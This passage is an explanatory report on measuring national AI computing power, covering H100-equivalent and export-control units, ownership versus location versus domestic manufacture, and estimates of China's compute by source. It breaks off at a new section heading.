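# Measuring national AI computing power, and how much of it a country can supply for itself

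## What is counted: chips, computing power and the meaning of "domestic"

National AI computing power, or compute, is the amount of computation a country can use to build and run AI. Analysts estimate it from chip makers' accounts, customs records, press reports and satellite images of data centres. Most have the United States and China in mind. The US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging how well that policy works requires some idea of how much compute China has and how much it could make on its own.

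The published estimates differ several-fold. Some of the difference comes from missing data, since smugglers don't report their shipments. But a surprising amount comes from the choice of unit and from what people mean when they call compute "Chinese", so two analysts with identical data can reach very different estimates.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called weights, and both building the network and using it consist mostly of repeating that operation on them. The best known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which include the H100 and H200 from its Hopper generation and the B200 and B300 from its newer Blackwell generation. Google designs its own chip, the TPU. China's leading designer is Huawei, which sells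 its AI chips under the name Ascend. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost all the world's advanced AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

The package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory beside them. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and linking the stack to the processor through thousands of very fine wires. In a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

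One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the work that goes into a model is a total, in FLOP. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Running at that speed for a day, one H100 would perform 1,979 × 10¹² × 86,400, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand of them would need 100 days to reach 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 of them would get there in a day. (Real workloads run well below the rated speed.)

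That work is either training or inference. In training, the developer builds a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusting the weights. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips working as one machine. Inference is running the finished model for users.

Estimates also mix up stocks and flows. The stock is all the chips a country has, and the flow is what it buys or makes in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Such totals go out of date quickly, because the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the latest year accounts for about 60% of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), so a country's share of the stock can differ widely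 from its share of the flow. Suppose a country acquired 20% of all AI computing power sold up to the end of last year, but only 5% of this year's sales. Its share of the stock would fall from 20% to 11%.

Most "stock" figures are sums of past sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind many other estimates, does not explicitly deduct retired chips, on the reasoning that old chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. It is also meant to count chips from delivery, which may be some time before anyone switches them on.

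### From chips to a common unit

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to mean much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but those chips to provide less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950 is newer than its Ascend 910C but has less computing power, because Huawei shrank the dies, probably so that fewer would be defective.

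The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To get this H100-equivalent (H100e), Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The comparison uses 8-bit precision, meaning that the chip represents each number with eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes each number less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that format to be widely used for inference, and for training at the major laboratories.

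US export law has a different unit, which largely cancels out the precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, defines total processing performance (TPP) for a chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates a second. The 2 is there because the industry treats each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets generally include that doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions, times the bit length. For the H100 this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or 989 × 16 = 15,824: about 15,800 either way. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score is the legal one. The Bureau and Epoch AI both use "dense" speeds and leave out the higher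 ones that makers quote for matrices in which the chip can skip some entries. Under the 2023 rule a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for sale to China. The H100 stands at more than three times that.

Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how a conversion works and where it is uncertain. Published figures put the chip at 780 to 800 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. At 800, its TPP is 800 × 16 = 12,800, and it is equivalent to 800 ÷ 989 = 0.81 of an H100. No 8-bit speed has been published. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is roughly double the 16-bit speed, between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion, which gives 0.76 to 0.81 of an H100. The conversion is less certain for the older 910B, whose 16-bit rating runs from 280 to 400 trillion depending on the variant, so 100,000 of them could be anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000 H100e.

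| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations/s) | Bit length | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 300 | 8 | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 0.81 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

The choice between counting at 8 bits and at 16 bits seldom matters, since most chips run twice as fast when the length is halved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a census, adds up performance at 16 bits, while Epoch AI counts at 8 bits, so countries' shares can be compared across the two, though not absolute speeds. The choice matters more when 4-bit formats are included, because Blackwell chips have a fast 4-bit mode that the H100 lacks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes Blackwell chips as substantially more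 powerful than Hopper chips at that precision. With each chip in its fastest format, a B300 performs 6.8 times as many operations a second as an H100, but its TPP is only 3.4 times as high. The B200, which preceded the B300, is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits.

The problem remains when chips are counted in B300-equivalents. A million H100s make about 290,000 B300-equivalents by TPP and under 150,000 by raw operations. The Ascend 950 comes to 0.15 of a B300 by either measure because, like the B300, it has a 4-bit mode, which runs at 2,000 trillion operations a second. The total for an older stock of chips can therefore halve depending on which measure is used, a detail that headlines rarely include.

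### Where arithmetic speed misleads

All these units leave out memory. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. That put its TPP near 2,400, half the main threshold. But Nvidia gave it high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, rates the H20 as arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

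This is because a language model produces an answer in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt together, and the chip's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights again for each token. For example, a hypothetical model might have 100 gigabytes of weights and run on a chip whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second. Each reading would take 25 milliseconds, so the chip could not make more than 40 passes a second, however fast its arithmetic. An operator can serve many users in the same pass, so that they share each reading of the weights, but this does not raise the limit on each user's speed.

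ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These equal 224,000 H100e under the standard conversion. Someone interested only in serving chatbots could fairly count them as at least 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times as many.

Chips can also be converted into H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. Epoch AI reports this measure alongside its main figures for Huawei, and Huawei compares better with Nvidia on it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, but has only 0.15 times the B300's 4-bit arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's projection of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 equals about 1% of Nvidia's output by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance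 Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Regulators now look at bandwidth too. In January 2026 the US government agreed to consider some chip sales to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, while the B300 exceeds them.

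Arithmetic speed is still the best single guide to training capacity. H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for estimating how large a model a country could train, but a poor one for estimating how many users the country could serve.

### Whose compute it is

After converting chips to a common unit, analysts still have to assign them to countries, and there are at least four ways to do it. Hosted compute is located in the country. Owned compute belongs to the country's firms, wherever the machines are. Home-made compute comes from chips whose processors and memory the country manufactured. Rented compute is capacity that the country's firms use remotely in data centres abroad owned by others.

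A data centre in Malaysia might hold 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, owned by an American cloud company and leased entirely to a Chinese AI developer. The 100,000 counts towards Malaysia's total if compute is measured by where it is hosted, towards the United States' if it is measured by who owns it, and towards China's if rented compute is included. Adding three national figures from sources that each use a different method would give 300,000. None of the 100,000 counts as home-made in any of the three countries, because the processors came from Taiwan and the memory, most likely, from South Korea. The example resembles a real cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That cluster is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese firms use remotely.

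Careful sources keep these questions apart. Epoch AI has separate datasets for where chips end up and who owns them, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers how much compute the leading developers use. American officials made similar distinctions in the January 2026 rule. A sale to a customer located in China can get case-by-case review, while a sale to a Chinese-headquartered firm located elsewhere faces a presumption of denial, and the exporter must separately list any remote users in China.

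"Domestic" can mean any of these. A Chinese company that "procured its compute domestically" might have bought Nvidia chips from a dealer in Shenzhen, rented time on a Chinese cloud provider's servers, or bought from Huawei. Even Huawei's chips are not clearly domestic. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. ChinaTalk still lists the 910C as homegrown compute, which is fair if the term refers to who designed and sold the chip, but wrong if it refers to what China can manufacture. The two definitions may give very different totals. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, whereas You and colleagues put it at about 800,000. They suggest that the Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

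In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring this kind of dependence by dividing a nation's sovereign compute by its total compute, which gives a score from 0 to 1. They compare compute to air power, where a country that buys its fighter aircraft abroad continues to depend on the seller, and one that flies from another nation's airfield can lose access to it. The ratio is sensible, but the score depends on how "sovereign" is defined. If a country uses 100 units of compute, of which its firms own 80 and its factories made 20, it scores 0.8 if "sovereign" means domestically owned and 0.2 if it means domestically made.

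The stricter sense of "domestic", home-made compute, is the one needed to judge whether China could keep training frontier models if foreign supply stopped. A foreign government can block new imports and cut off access to rented servers. Imported chips already in place will keep running for some years, but they will eventually need replacing, and Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled ones. It is much harder, though not impossible, for outsiders to interrupt the supply of chips that a country makes from its own silicon and memory. China still buys some of its chipmaking tools abroad, so even a fully home-made Ascend chip depends on foreign machinery.

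## How national shares of AI computing power are estimated

Estimates of China's AI computing power range from just over 5% of the world total, based on who owns the chips, to more than half the American total, based on the electrical capacity of data centres. Nearly all such figures measure computing power that a country hosts or that its firms own, and give little indication of how much it could make for itself. Analysts produce them by tracing chip sales to buyers, listing known chip clusters, adding up electrical capacity, or counting data centres and servers. Each method misses something different, and the omissions usually matter more for China than for the United States.

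### Tracing chip sales to their owners

Chip makers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, but companies listed on a stock exchange must report their revenue, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue. Its *Methodology* for chip sales is most detailed on Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports as "Compute", which covers AI chips and servers but leaves out most of the networking equipment that links them. This revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each product. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's average price to estimate the number of chips sold, and multiplies that number by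 the chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100 equivalents (H100e).

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 in a complete system at $33,000 to $42,000, so the revenue corresponds to 262,000 to 333,000 chips. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, the total is 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

Price is the least reliable input. Large customers negotiate unpublished discounts, and Nvidia sells some of its chips inside servers, which contain other expensive parts. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the eight chips alone. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overestimates the number of chips. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by using wide price ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024.

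One good check on the result comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October of that year. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted dies, and each package contains two.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Errors of 8% and 15% are small for a method that relies on press reports of prices, but the Blackwell shortfall matters more because each Blackwell GPU has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

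There is less evidence on other companies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of Google's total payments to Broadcom by a price per chip, which it calculates from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips rely mainly on a volume that Amazon disclosed, and those for Huawei rely mainly on outside analysts' estimates.

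These estimates can change substantially. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions in January 2026 about how quickly Google switched to newer TPUs raised the estimated computing power of its TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. In March, a disclosure by Amazon led Epoch AI to lower its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. In most of Epoch AI's published 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

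The world total depends heavily on the date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a figure of more than 15 million H100e, dated 8 January 2026, but this figure drew on Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million of these would have been running by then.

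The stock is certainly much larger now. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the whole stock had grown from 15 million H100e in the autumn of 2025 at the 2.6-fold annual rate of 8-bit compute, it would have reached nearly 40 million a year later, though this is only an extrapolation.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Around half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners splits that half among the five using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It uses the operating capacity of xAI's data centres to estimate the chips held by xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired. For China, it uses the revenue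 that Nvidia reports from Chinese customers, then adds AMD's sales to China and Huawei's chips.

By this measure, Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned a quarter of the world total, about 5 million H100e, mostly in TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100e, which is less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned. The Chinese share had been falling.

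China's share of spending on Nvidia chips was much higher than its share of the computing power they provided. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, but most of that money went on the slowed-down H20. Each H20 cost around $12,200 and provided 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e), or about $81,000 per H100e. Customers elsewhere paid about $28,200 for an H100 or H200. If all of Nvidia's other revenue had come from those two chips, China's 13% of the revenue would have bought about 5% of the computing power.

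Epoch AI's total for China excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), an analyst of chip smuggling, estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the two together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The total also omits Huawei's sales before 2024 and the chips of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch AI includes in its sales data but not in its ownership data. Errors in the American figures can be as large as the whole Chinese total. Google's TPUs come to almost 4 million H100e, so a revision of 36% changes Google's holdings by about a million, as much as all Chinese companies together owned in the recorded data.

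Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even where outside investors own part of the data centre. It attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI owns almost none by this measure. But OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), more than the recorded holdings of all Chinese companies. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, used about 1.6 million, all of which counts as American because Google is the owner.

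### Following chips across borders

Ownership data do not show where chips are located. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and a chip in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt is still counted as Amazon's. Customs records can help locate chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and nearly every one has to cross a border. Epoch AI combined such records with data on domestic production and estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

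The 72% share located in the United States and the hyperscalers' 71% share measure different things and are close largely by chance. The hyperscalers' share includes their machines in Europe and Asia. It excludes chips owned by xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and every other American owner, which count towards the 72% if they are in the United States.

Customs data also contain errors, because two countries can record the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. The gap also affects estimates of national shares, since an analyst using Chinese import records would count those servers in China, while one using Malaysian export records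 would count most of them in Malaysia.

### Listing known clusters

In a census, researchers search press reports, company announcements and official documents for clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. They record the location, owner and chips of each cluster, then add up the computing power by country. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the GPU clusters that Epoch AI had recorded, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares, largely because technology companies now own most of the big machines and most of those companies are American.

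Many entries involve guesswork. When a company announces only how much electricity a site will use, Epoch AI's researchers estimate the number of chips from that. For xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, they knew that 550,000 Nvidia chips of two types were planned and that the first 110,000 would be GB200s, so they split the remainder evenly between the two types. The French company Sesterce promised 500,000 GPUs at two sites with a combined 600 megawatts. That much power would not support so many chips, so the researchers relied on the power figure and entered 300,000 chips, 150,000 for each site. At another French site, they could not tell whether "500,000 chips" meant single GPUs or units with two GPUs each, so the site could have 500,000 GPUs or a million.

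Coverage is a larger problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind the census, estimates that the list captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The Chinese clusters in the sample, which made up 15% of its performance, therefore had only 1.5–3% of the world total. Applying that 15% share to the whole world assumes that researchers found about the same fraction of the computing power in each country. The paper argues that the sample's distribution is broadly representative, but acknowledges that coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of hardware.

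The estimated shares depend heavily on the assumption that the researchers found Chinese clusters as often as clusters elsewhere. If they found Chinese clusters only half as often, China's true share would be about 26% and the American share 65%. If they found them twice as often, China's share would be 8% and the American share 81%. There are reasons to expect the Chinese data to be worse. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same census and treated its Chinese figures as a lower bound, because the researchers had included only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. But American coverage has gaps too, since hyperscalers don't have to announce every cluster, and it is not known how the gaps in the two countries compare.

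### Adding up electrical capacity

Electricity is easier to observe than chips. Data-centre operators need grid connections, substations and cooling equipment, which are difficult to hide, and utilities plan for them years ahead. The International Energy Agency put the capacity of data centres at 52 gigawatts (GW) in the United States and 28 GW in China at the end of 2025. China's capacity was therefore 54% of the American total, a far higher ratio than any count of chips gives.

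These gigawatts cover all data centres, most of which store files, process payments, stream video and host websites rather than run AI. The 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 needed a little over 10 GW for the chips alone. Scaling up to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives about 13 GW, and doubling that for servers, cooling and other overheads, as Epoch AI suggests, gives about 27 GW worldwide. The United States and China together had 80 GW, so AI would have accounted for only about a third of their capacity even if every AI chip had been in those two countries. By July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so its share is growing.

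A gigawatt also supports more computing power each year. OpenAI ran about 103,000 H100e on 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. As the company moved to newer chips, its computing power per gigawatt rose from roughly 500,000 H100e to 900,000. A country with older or less efficient chips gets less computing power from the same electricity.

To turn capacity into compute, an analyst would therefore need to know

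AI compute = electrical capacity × share used for AI × H100e per gigawatt

and the second and third terms are seldom available by country. Suppose that a quarter of American capacity served AI at 900,000 H100e per gigawatt, and a tenth of Chinese capacity did so at 500,000. The United States would have 52 × 0.25 × 900,000 = 11.7 million H100e and China 28 × 0.1 × 500,000 = 1.4 million. An advantage of less than two to one in gigawatts would become one of more than eight to one in computing power. The two AI shares are invented, but they give totals close to those from chip sales.

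Electrical capacity works well for a single site where the operator and the chips are known. Epoch AI uses it for xAI and OpenAI. It is also useful for judging how much AI hardware a country could install if it had the chips. For that purpose, China's 28 GW is more informative than its 5% share of chip ownership.

### Counting data centres and servers

The crudest method is to count data centres. The insurer Allianz Trade counts 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The figure is popular because directories of data centres are easy to find, but it gives the same weight to a bank's server room and a campus for training frontier models. Dividing the International Energy Agency's 52 gigawatts by 5,427 gives an average of just under 10 megawatts. The planned second phase of Colossus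 2 would count as one data centre but would need about 1,560 megawatts, roughly as much as 160 average ones.

Counts of cloud regions have the same weakness. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft sells under one location name. Providers publish lists of their regions, which show where customers can rent machines and often which chips are on offer, but not how many chips there are, so a region with 1,000 GPUs counts the same as one with 100,000.

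Server counts at least take size into account. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the United States 33.4 million installed servers, China 21.2 million and the United Kingdom, in third place, 2.7 million. These counts are weak evidence of American leadership in AI, which MUFG uses them to show. An ordinary server contains no AI chips, while a single rack of Nvidia's newest systems has 72 GPUs and costs around $3 million.

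### Why China's position varies so much

The results spread out as follows. The last column divides the American figure by the Chinese one.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners, end of 2025 | AI compute by owner | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Epoch AI, customs, since 2022 | AI compute by location | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
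| Epoch AI, clusters, May 2025 | Known AI clusters by location | about 75% | 15% | 5 |
| International Energy Agency, end of 2025 | All data-centre electrical capacity | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| MUFG, 2026 | All installed servers | 33.4 million | 21.2 million | 1.6 |

The largest change in the ratio, from 5 to 1.9, is between sources that count AI chips and sources that count data centres of every kind. China has over a billion internet users, whose shopping, payments and video require many ordinary servers. American export controls restrict advanced AI chips but not most of that equipment. China could therefore have a large conventional data-centre industry and little AI compute, and the figures suggest that it does.

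Much of the difference among the three sources that count AI chips comes from which chips they include. Customs records and the census count chips by where they are, so they can include chips in China that the ownership data miss, including smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025. That is about 3% of the world stock, enough to explain a good part of the gap between the 5% and 10% estimates.

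The estimates also differ in the dates they cover. The census figure is from May 2025, shortly after the United States stopped sales of the H20. In the following months, American companies installed Blackwell chips in very large numbers while Nvidia's official exports to China were on hold, so China's share would have fallen even if no chips had been removed there. The customs estimate covers everything since 2022, so it partly reflects the early period when Chinese companies could still buy fast Nvidia chips.

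A stock of older chips also looks larger when analysts count machines than when they count H100e. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, has about a third of the H100's speed at 16 bits, and server counts include even older machines.

Of these figures, about 10% of the world total is the most defensible estimate of how much AI compute is located in China. The ownership estimate leaves out too much, and the census covers too small a sample. The gap between 5% and 15% still matters, because at the end of 2025 it was the difference between 1 million and 3 million H100e.

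### When planned data centres enter the count

The most misleading rankings count announced machines along with existing ones. A ranking published on Voronoi (2025), a chart-sharing site, lists the United States at 39.6 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates at more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia at over 7 million. Chip makers worldwide had sold only about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The American total is listed as nearly half of global compute, which implies a world total of around 80 million, four times what had been sold.

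Dividing the Emirates' total computing power by its number of chips would have exposed the mistake. The ranking lists about 188,000 chips for the country, so each would need the computing power of 122 H100s, but a B200 has that of only about 2.5.

The numbers almost certainly come from Epoch AI's cluster census, which lists planned sites alongside existing ones. Its largest Emirati entry is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100e. The second phase of Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI, adds 2.5 million, which brings the sum to 22.5 million, nearly all of the Emirati total. The Saudi total can be accounted for in the same way, since two phases of a data centre at Neom (5.1 million and 0.5 million) and one by the Saudi company Humain (1.5 million) add up to 7.1 million.

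Epoch AI's researchers labelled all these entries as planned and their performance as a very rough estimate. They took the promised electrical capacity and multiplied it by the efficiency they expected of chips in the year of completion. For the Abu Dhabi campus:

5 × 10⁹ watts × 4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt = 2 × 10²² operations per second

Dividing by the H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives 20 million H100e. The assumed efficiency is more than three times the figure the researchers used for sites with GB200 chips, which would give the same campus about 6 million H100e. Most of the computing power that placed the Emirates second in the world thus depended on chips and buildings that did not yet exist.

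Adding the entries also counts some capacity twice. Stargate UAE is part of the 5 GW campus, and the first 300 MW at Neom are part of the 1.5 GW in the later entry. The researchers had no chip numbers for many of the planned sites. The ranking's H100e total seems to include all the sites and its chip total only those with a chip count, which would explain the impossible figure of 122 H100e per chip.

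The American figure has the same problem. The census includes twelve planned US sites totalling about 36.6 million H100e, and more than half of that comes from a single rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI's researchers rated "unlikely". They also noted that Microsoft had paused some construction at a site in Wisconsin, and that Oracle might never build one of its clusters.

Federal Reserve staff avoided the problem by putting existing and planned clusters in separate charts. They left China out of the chart of plans because too little is known about its projects. Even if every plan were carried out, a ranking based on announcements would favour countries whose developers publicise their projects. A Gulf state seeking foreign investors has good reason to publish its planned capacity in gigawatts, while a Chinese company that obtained its chips through a middleman would probably rather not disclose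 them.

### Europe, the Gulf and other importers

The gap between hosting compute and controlling it is often widest outside the United States and China. According to the customs estimate, all other countries together received about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Foreign companies own much of the compute these countries host, and almost none of it uses domestically made chips.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu grade countries at three levels: whether there are AI data centres on the country's territory, whether a domestic company provides the cloud service, and whether the chips come from a domestic supplier. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Germany with Nvidia chips, Germany passes only at the first level. If a German company ran the data centre with the same chips, Germany would pass at the first two levels but still depend on an American chip supplier.

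The levels matter because they give different governments power over the same machines. The host government can tax and regulate the data centre, or cut off its electricity. The cloud provider's home government can order the provider to refuse certain customers. The government with authority over the chip supplier can block sales of replacement or additional chips.

Some of the planned sites in Epoch AI's census show how these combinations arise. These sites were plans in 2025, so their sizes reflect ambitions rather than what exists.

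| Planned site | Host country | Who builds, owns or uses it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW campus, Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | The Emirati firm G42 builds it and operates it with US companies | Not specified | 20 million |
| Humain, second phase | Saudi Arabia | Humain, a Saudi company | Nvidia and probably AMD | 1.5 million |
| Fluidstack campus | France | French and Emirati investors; Mistral, a French AI developer, is a user | Probably Nvidia | 1.3 million |
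| Reliance, Jamnagar | India | Reliance, an Indian company | Nvidia | 1.1 million |
| Nebius, New Jersey | United States | Nebius, a Dutch company | Nvidia | 380,000 |

The Abu Dhabi campus would be the largest AI site outside the United States, but its computing power is hard to assign to one country. The land and the builder are Emirati, while American companies would help run the site and OpenAI would use part of it. A ranking by location would count all of its computing power as Emirati. Epoch AI's ownership method would credit American cloud companies with any chips they controlled. Humain and Reliance are simpler cases because a domestic company owns the site and only the chips are foreign.

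The French campus would help a European developer train models in Europe, using foreign money and chips. At the Nebius site, a European company would own compute in the United States, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The Nebius site would add 380,000 H100e to Europe's total if compute is counted by owner, but nothing if it is counted by location.

Liu and Turobov (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge, found similar splits across the whole AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. Their *AI supply chain country report* separates what a country's companies do anywhere in the world from what happens on its territory under foreign ownership. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four, including plants where foreign firms package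 and test chips. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that the government has control.

The United States is also an importer, and by far the largest. According to the Allianz Trade study, it has tripled its purchases of advanced AI-related products since 2023, because even Nvidia, Google and Amazon have TSMC make their chips in Taiwan. The United States passes at the levels of territory, cloud provider and chip supplier, but most of its 72% would count as foreign if the test were where chips are made. However, American companies design those chips, and the US government can decide who else may buy them. This gives it a kind of control over compute in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Jamnagar that the host countries lack.

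## China's computing power, counted by source

China's compute is harder to count than America's because much of it reaches Chinese companies by routes that leave few records. Chips they bought legally from Nvidia appear in Nvidia's accounts. Smuggled chips appear mainly in indictments and news reports, and chips rented in foreign data centres are hardly recorded anywhere. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk estimated each source separately and added up the results. Each estimate has a 90% range, which the analyst thinks has a nine-in-ten chance of containing the true value.

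| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Smuggled and rented chips make up half of that total but account for more than three-quarters of the uncertainty, measured by adding up the widths of the four sources' ranges.

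The range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its ends match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Legal imports and Chinese chips

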